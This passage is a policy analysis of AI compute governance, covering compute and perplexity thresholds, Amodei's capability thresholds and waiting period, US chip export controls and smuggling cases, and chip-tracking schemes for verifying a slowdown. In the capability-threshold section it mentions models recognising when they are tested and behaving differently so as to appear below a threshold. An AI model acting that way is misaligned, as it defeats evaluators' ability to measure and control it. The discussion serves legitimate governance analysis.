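Sara Hooker (2024), then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models overtook within a year. One of these, Meta's Llama 3 8B, used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, based on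 the models' published sizes and the amount of text they processed.

Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust over time, for example by covering a fixed top percentage of models. Hooker also recommended an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve closer inspection. The largest runs have usually produced the most capable models, so new dangers are likely to appear in those models first. Without such a filter, regulators would have to examine far more developers, including start-ups that could hardly afford the scrutiny. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise treat compute as an initial filter and oppose using it alone to decide what precautions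 a developer must take.

This is a good defence of using thresholds to find new capabilities, but a weaker one of using them to stop known capabilities from spreading. The two aims require the threshold to move in opposite directions. To keep covering only the largest runs, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to rise about fivefold a year, reaching 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> after two years. To keep covering models of the same capability, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> over the same period if algorithms improve threefold a year.

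In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that an agency could keep such criteria up to date. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, as American law already does in banking and insurance. The rules would still cover such a company if it reached a dangerous capability through reinforcement learning or inference, but they would not cover a small company that distilled someone else's model.

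### Pachocki's limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on AI development based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the correct tokens received probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

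log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to this power. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexity scores for the company's models on its internal code. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

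| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later internal model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal also does not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who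 would verify it.

The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it still works when pretraining methods improve. A limit of 0.70 would cover a model that reached 0.70 even if the developer needed only a third as much compute to get there. This may soon matter a lot, because Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental pretraining advances in quick succession as early as 2027. If algorithmic progress reached tenfold a year, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold would, after one year, miss a model as capable as one that originally met it.

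Perplexity has an equally large gap. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't capture improvements outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Reinforcement learning and reasoning produced most of OpenAI's progress in those years. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

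Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare. A model that divides text into longer tokens must make a harder prediction at each step, so its perplexity can be higher even if it predicts the whole text equally well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem, while Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A common test set and a score per character of text would solve part of the problem. But a company near the limit could make its model look weaker than it was by training on less of the kind of text the test uses.

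Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, though it must be above zero because some of what people write is impossible to predict. If the lowest possible score is 0.50, a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a third of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same drop removes two thirds, and probably brings a much larger gain in ability. This makes it hard to choose a safe distance between one limit and the next.

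A regulator enforcing a perplexity limit would still need compute data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting the model's final score on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator could likewise use the planned size of a run and the results of smaller ones to estimate before training whether the run would cross the limit. Compute records would also help expose false scores, because a developer would need to explain a surprisingly poor result from a very large run. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, was unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone.

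### Amodei's capability thresholds and waiting period

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules on the pace of frontier development. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

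Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power as a way to control the pace of AI development. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or release of a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei's essay doesn't propose values for the thresholds. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

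Capability thresholds can catch dangerous models that compute and perplexity thresholds miss. If reinforcement learning, distillation or extra inference makes a model dangerous, a good test should reveal it, whatever the training cost. The weakness of capability thresholds is that the tests may be unreliable. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, described the science of capability evaluation as underdeveloped, partly because nobody knows how much later improvements will add to a model's tested abilities. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently under test could appear to be below a threshold it has passed.

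An agency can test a finished model before release, but to block training it would have to rely on a forecast or test partly trained versions. For either, it would need to know when each large run began and how much compute the developer planned to use. Amodei's proposal therefore still needs compute data, even though compute would no longer determine whether a model was allowed.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban would have the same measurement problems, because a court would still need a way to decide which models qualified.

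The speed limit, by contrast, would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait, which is meant to prevent a model from designing the next one without human involvement and to give researchers time to study the new model first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which projects count as safety work.

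The delay may be short. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September of gaining an extra year or two. These results come from one model with uncertain assumptions, but the reasoning is sound as long as each generation is only a modest improvement on the last. Häggström (2026) assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

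Cheaper compute could also weaken a waiting period. If rents halved, a developer with a fixed budget could run twice as many copies of its older model to make up for some of the help it was forgoing from the new one. How much it made up would depend on whether more copies can replace a better model. To enforce the wait, a regulator would need to know which model ran on which chips and for what purpose, which it could not learn from the total FLOP used to train the model.

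Under its June framework, Anthropic would review its compute threshold at least once a year and later replace it with capability thresholds, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time. Until capability tests are more reliable, compute remains the easiest way to decide whom to test.

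## Do export controls still bind when chips are plentiful?

Export controls restrict who can get advanced chips, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. A surplus doesn't change these rules, but it gives chipmakers more reason to lobby against them and data-centre owners more reason to accept Chinese customers. It can also make smuggling more profitable if chips become cheaper outside China but stay scarce inside it. Controls on the machines and memory needed to make chips should remain more effective, because their effect depends less on the market for finished GPUs.

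### Five places to restrict supply

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the American controls. A company that wants to export a restricted item must apply for a licence. The bureau either judges each application on its merits or starts from a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost always refuse.

| Point in the supply chain | What US rules restrict | How a chip surplus could weaken the control |
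|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Sales of advanced machines and software to China, including some made abroad | Very little in the short run, since new machines take years to affect output |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Production of advanced chips for designers the US has not approved | Factories with spare capacity have more reason to accept doubtful customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need | Memory makers look for new buyers |
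| Finished chips | Sales to China, to Chinese-owned companies anywhere and to several other countries | Sellers lobby harder and smugglers can buy more easily |
| Cloud access | Large-scale rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies | Owners of empty data centres want tenants |

The equipment and memory controls come mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule created eight new categories of controlled goods, revised eight others and extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. Without that extension, the controls would miss a lot of equipment and memory, because the most important lithography machines come from the Netherlands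 and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korean companies.

The main rule on fabrication is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does, must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise or the designer has approval. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been accused of evading such controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote that Huawei's performance gains came from a chip obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

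The US has restricted sales of finished AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply companies outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI plans one of its largest sites, have a separate licence requirement, with an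 exception for certain preapproved companies.

### The terms for H200 sales to China

Chinese companies can still buy some American chips legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip qualifies for this review if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

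The exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
- making the chips will not use factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use;
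- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country.

The US government also takes a 25% fee, according to legal commentary on JD Supra. The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States. Exports of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

The first two conditions are hard to meet in a shortage. With American customers waiting 26 to 40 weeks for B300s, an exporter would struggle to show that its sales to China delayed none of them, although the rule allows for normal waiting times. In a surplus, almost any exporter could meet both conditions. The political argument that exports deprive American buyers of chips would also lose force, because a start-up has no grounds to object to those exports when it no longer has to wait and its supplier is offering it discounts.

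The 50% cap does not loosen in the same way, because it depends on how much American customers have received. Suppose they have received two million units of a product, so that China may receive one million. If they then take only another 100,000 because demand has collapsed, the cap rises by 50,000, however many chips are unsold. In a long slump, the cap could become the main legal limit on the number of chips shipped to China.

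So far, few of the chips approved for China seem to have arrived, and neither the cap nor a lack of willing buyers has been the main constraint. The bureau approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million sought, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Counting each chip as one H100-equivalent, they would be about three quarters of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. But Reuters reported in May that Nvidia had delivered none of the H200s, and a Commerce official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

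### Lobbying in a shortage and in a surplus

Chipmakers wanted to sell to China even when chips were becoming scarce. One-year H100 rents were already rising in early December 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and several senators and argued that restricting Nvidia would only help Chinese firms such as Huawei. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Congress was planning to drop limits on overseas chip sales from a defence bill, which Bloomberg called a win for Nvidia's lobbying. A group of senators responded with a bill that would have blocked licences, for at least 30 months, for any chip more powerful than those already allowed. Trump announced the H200 policy a few days later.

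A surplus would make sales to China worth far more to Nvidia. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 in the United States and costs $10,000 to make. In a shortage, each chip sold in China is one that an American customer would have bought, so Nvidia must charge the Chinese buyer $40,000 to make as much after the government's 25% fee. In a surplus, the chip has no American buyer, and Nvidia makes money at any price above about $13,300. It would gain at even lower prices on chips whose components it has already promised to buy. The government would also collect more from the fee if sales to China rose, which gives officials their own reason to approve them.

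Political events can matter more than either side of this calculation. The November 2026 rule tightened the controls while short-term Blackwell rents were slipping. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Officials also disagreed about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. According to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions, while Trump defended Lutnick for trying to protect relations with China.

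### Renting chips outside China

For several years, Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they could not buy at home. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries rose quickly up the list of chip importers as American controls on China tightened. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* says such rentals were not illegal before November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly disagrees, saying exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's compute.

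The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days and take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The limit therefore blocks frontier training but still allows experiments and a fair amount of inference.

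WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned data centres have no exemption from this part of the rule. The firm also doubts whether the bureau has the legal power to impose all of it. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it clearer authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

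The rule covers chips that are already installed, unlike most export controls. If an owner starts renting existing chips to Chinese customers above the limit, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

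The threat of losing access to new chips is weaker in a surplus. It would seriously hurt a Malaysian operator that needs a steady supply to serve a long list of customers, but an operator whose data centre is half empty has little use for new chips. A Chinese tenant may be all that keeps that operator from defaulting on its loans, so it might decide to take the rent and accept the restrictions. The US could still add the company to its trade blacklist, and lenders would probably avoid it.

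A Chinese company could also spread its work across many data centres, each below the limit. The rule adds together only sites that share computing work over a network. With 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, a company could run many experiments, though not one large pretraining run. It might also rent through an intermediary. The rule covers indirect access, and suppliers are expected to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre cannot identify who owns its customers. But data centre owners have less reason to check this when they are short of tenants.

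CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expected operators with Chinese customers to suffer most and new projects to be delayed by months. If these operators give up their Chinese customers, they will offer the chips to everyone else, as some had begun to do by late November. The rule could lower chip rental prices outside China and raise them in China.

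### The price gap

Smugglers profit from the difference between two prices:

profit per chip = price in China − price elsewhere − cost of smuggling

The table assumes that smuggling costs $8,000 per chip, including false paperwork, transport and an allowance for lost shipments and fines. All the prices are invented.

| Market conditions | Price elsewhere | Price in China | Gap | Profit per chip |
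|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage everywhere | $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Prices fall equally in both markets | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Prices fall only outside China | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Prices fall only in China | $40,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |

If prices fall by $10,000 in both markets, the smuggler's profit stays the same, but if they fall by that much only outside China, it grows sixfold. A slowdown that covered only American developers would look like the third row, because Chinese developers would still want as many chips as before. The fourth row shows what could happen if the US licensed more H200 sales to China or Huawei made more chips. Legal exports can put smugglers out of business, but only by supplying China with the chips that the controls were meant to keep out.

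A surplus also makes chips easier to buy without attracting attention. When Nvidia has a waiting list, it can reserve its chips for customers it knows well. Creditors selling a bankrupt neocloud's servers are likely to be less careful about who buys them.

The current gap is hard to measure. SMM, a Chinese price-reporting company, gives 85,000 yuan a month as the highest rent for an H100 unit around Shanghai. If a unit is a standard eight-GPU server, that is about $2.08 per GPU-hour at seven yuan to the dollar. A buyer in southern China budgeted up to 134,000 yuan a month for an H200 unit, or about $3.28 per GPU-hour on the same assumptions. The H100 figure is lower than the $2.74 that American neoclouds charged in October, but the American index does not cover monthly rentals of single servers, so these quotes don't show that compute is cheaper in China.

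In SMM's figures for China, an H100 machine was on sale for 3.4 million yuan, or 40 months' rent at the highest rate, which looks expensive for what it earns. SMM warns that a single sale price is not enough to judge the market. A high price relative to rent would make sense if Chinese companies had been renting abroad, since foreign data centres would hold down rents in China without making it easier to own a machine there. If this explanation is right, Chinese rents should rise relative to American ones as the new rule takes effect.

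Waters suggests that chips have been piling up in Southeast Asia because of the licence requirement, and mentions an Asian provider renting B200s for $5 an hour. That price dates from the start of November, about two weeks before the rule appeared, so it can't be evidence of the rule's effects.

### Chips that reached Chinese users

The approvals for 879,000 chips are the best-documented of the late-2026 disclosures, since they come from the government's licensing data. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. These sales were legal, and approval does not mean the chips were delivered.

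Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Anews describes an indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines, so that the real ones could go to China unnoticed. Prosecutors still have to prove these accusations. In late November, Bloomberg reported that banned Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre, according to Waters.

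Megaspeed is the case with the greatest political effect. The company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. The US and Singapore are investigating it, and the US has put it and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed told CNA that its business was "legitimate and lawful". Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. These facts don't establish how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, ended up in China. Some may have stayed in its data centres and served Chinese customers remotely, in which case they would fall under the rental rules.

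The allegations against AMD are weaker. Hunterbrook, a firm that bets on falling share prices and publishes investigations, said blacklisted Chinese organisations had received updated software for AMD's chips. Hunterbrook stood to gain from the almost 10% fall in AMD's shares that followed. AMD replied that the reports misrepresented its business, according to Newcomer. A software update could suggest that an organisation has AMD chips, but not how or when it got them.

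Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are, because they show where the seller sent the bill. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most went straight to other countries, and much of that trade was legitimate, since companies often pay for goods in one country and receive them in another.

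### China's own chips and the ones it already has

China makes far fewer AI chips than American companies buy. *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (Tom's Hardware, July 2025) reported an estimate from Moolenaar's committee that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year. American companies were planning to deploy over 14 million AI processors. The estimate assumes that SMIC's production was no higher than in 2024, and Moolenaar used it to argue for tighter controls. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its better 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei achieved this, the H200s and MI325Xs approved for Chinese companies would provide more computing power than those 910Cs.

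Memory may limit Chinese output as much as chip-making does. Moolenaar's letter says Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, outperforms Huawei's products, particularly in high-bandwidth memory. Fast memory matters most for inference, so export controls on memory affect how many customers Chinese companies can serve as well as how large a model they can train.

Controls on new chips do nothing about the ones already in China. A server that a company bought legally in 2022, or smuggled in last year, will keep running until it breaks or costs too much to operate. The controls work slowly, by limiting the growth of China's stock while everyone else's increases. Suppose China has 10% of the world's AI compute and can't add any more. If the rest of the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, China's share falls to 4.3% after one year and 1.7% after two. If a slump halves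 spending elsewhere, as in the earlier example, that stock grows only 1.45-fold a year, and China's share is still 7.1% after one year and 5% after two.

Export controls give the United States an advantage only as long as American companies keep buying chips that Chinese companies can't. A long training slowdown could therefore weaken the controls even if no chips are smuggled.

### Controls and the American lead

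Many American politicians think the US needs a large lead in compute to stay ahead of China. Moolenaar argues that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, will drive AI progress. *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (Lokmat Times, 2025) reports that senators opposing the H200 policy cited DeepSeek's statement that its biggest obstacle to competing with US companies was its lack of advanced American chips.

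On this view, a slowdown makes controls more important. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and pause for six. Their lead shrinks to three months if Chinese developers keep progressing at the old American pace, but only to six if controls hold them to half that pace. With controls, American developers could therefore pause for longer before losing the lead, and a government worried about China would be more willing to let them.

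The argument depends on controls slowing Chinese progress, and on when the controls start. Over the next six months, Chinese developers will mostly use chips they already have, so a restriction introduced on the first day of a pause would have little effect before the pause ended. Controls also don't stop Chinese developers from improving their algorithms or training on the outputs of American models. To protect a lead during a short pause, the US would need effective controls in place for at least a year beforehand.

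Nvidia and AMD argue the opposite, that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Investors seem to expect a large market for Chinese chips. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, raised 8 billion yuan in its stock-market debut in December 2025, and its shares rose about 500%. But both American companies would profit from looser rules, and China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips for years before the 2022 controls.

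The effect of H200 imports on Huawei depends on whether it lacks customers or production capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, imports won't reduce its output, and Chinese companies will have both its chips and Nvidia's. If it is short of customers, cheap imports could take away the sales it needs to improve its designs. Huawei's limited output and Chinese demand for 3.4 million American chips suggest that capacity is the bigger problem for now. The chipmakers' argument would be stronger in a surplus, because Nvidia could sell in China at prices that Huawei might not be able to match. As a compromise, Moolenaar has suggested that the US allow only chips slightly better than the best ones China can make in large numbers. Chinese buyers would still have a reason to choose American chips, but they would not get chips close to the frontier.

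Tighter controls could also make it harder to agree on a joint slowdown. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls after the November rule, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. Chinese leaders may see little point in limiting their own training if the US is using the time to increase its lead. But the US could also offer to loosen the controls as part of a deal. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that the new rules could be a "fresh bargaining chip" for Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping that week. The US could, for example, approve more chip sales if China agreed to limit training and allow inspections of the data centres that received the chips.

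A joint slowdown would also be easier to combine with the controls than an American one. If developers in both countries trained less, chip prices would fall in both markets, and smugglers would have no more to gain than before. If only American developers slowed down, the price gap between the two markets would widen just as the US was relying most heavily on its controls.

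## Could inspectors check a slowdown by watching chips?

Inspectors could probably confirm that a large, declared data centre had stopped pretraining. They would have much more trouble spotting reinforcement learning, or training on a thousand chips that nobody had declared. To check a slowdown fully, they would have to count chips as factories make them, record who owns them, find the large clusters, work out what those clusters are running and respond to any breach.

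The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the United States and China would lead the inspections.

### Counting chips at the factory

Chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory. Most AI chips use a TSMC process that probably only two or three factories can run. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. They would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, which two or three companies dominate.

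There are so few factories that this could begin fairly soon, and arms inspectors have done similar work. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years.

The largest error would come from chips that left the factory before the count began. China's own chip industry could add more untracked chips if it stayed outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. If inspectors missed 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, those 160,000 could perform about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, five times the threshold in California's law.

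### Registering owners and customers

MIRI's draft would require governments to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices, within 120 days. Each entry would list the chips' location, type, serial numbers and network connections. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified that they were destroyed, so an owner could not report a working chip as scrap and then sell it.

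Existing rules cover only part of what inspectors would need to check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, says a unique identity for each chip would make inspections much easier.

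A register of owners doesn't show who rents the chips. Cloud companies know who pays them and how many connected GPUs each customer has, and the US rule on remote access already relies on that knowledge. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre won't give information about its customers, the law presumes that its chip supplier knows of a prohibited use.

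The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. To rely on that exemption, a data centre has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is computing. A developer could still spread its work across several cloud companies, so a regulator would need to combine those companies' records.

### What a slump would do to the register

The register would become less accurate as chips changed hands. If a share r of registered chips is resold each year, and a share u of those sales goes unreported, then after n years

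coverage = (1 − r × u)<sup>n</sup>

The table starts with 16 million registered chips and assumes that a chip never returns once it drops off the register. The resale and reporting rates are invented.

| Market | Chips resold each year | Sales not reported | Coverage after three years | Chips missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 10% | 98.5% | 0.24 million |
| Slump with many small buyers | 20% | 25% | 85.7% | 2.3 million |
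| Slump with a few large buyers | 20% | 1% | 99.4% | 0.1 million |

With many small buyers, chips with more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would drop off the register. Adding new chips could make this loss look small. If the total stock tripled over the three years and every new chip stayed on the register, the register would still cover 95% of chips, even with the same 2.3 million missing.

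How easily inspectors could track chips would depend on who bought those of bankrupt neoclouds, many of which are heavily in debt. A hyperscaler could take over a whole site and leave the servers where they were. If creditors instead auctioned the servers in small lots, inspectors would have many new owners to track. Lower prices would also increase the number of clusters to watch, since 16 H100s at half their 2025 price would cost only $250,000. Bankruptcy courts could reduce these problems by approving sales only to registered buyers.

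A change of tenant can raise the same problem. In April, the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended its contract with Megaspeed, the company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, that could power about 49,000 GPUs. A register would need to show whether the servers had stayed, moved or changed owner.

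### Finding large clusters

Inspectors could look for data centres by their heavy power use and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests they could also use the records of companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment. Inside a declared site, cameras could show whether anyone had removed or tampered with chips. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

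The table shows how easily MIRI thinks inspectors could find clusters of different sizes, and how long each cluster would take to reach two training limits if it ran at 40% of peak speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very high | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 3 days | 10 months |
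| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Probably low | 10 months | 80 years |

MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be much harder to enforce than a ban on runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer with a thousand undeclared H100s could exceed the lower limit in a month, and inspectors might never find so few chips.

### Checking a chip's location

Software can roughly locate a chip without an inspector visiting it. A trusted server sends a message to the machine holding the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than five milliseconds, the machine must be less than 500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. If the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip could be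 in Malaysia but not in China.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can use network delay in this way to estimate which country a chip is in, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Customers install the software themselves. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. The older Hopper chips lack that check, and they are the most likely to reach the second-hand market first.

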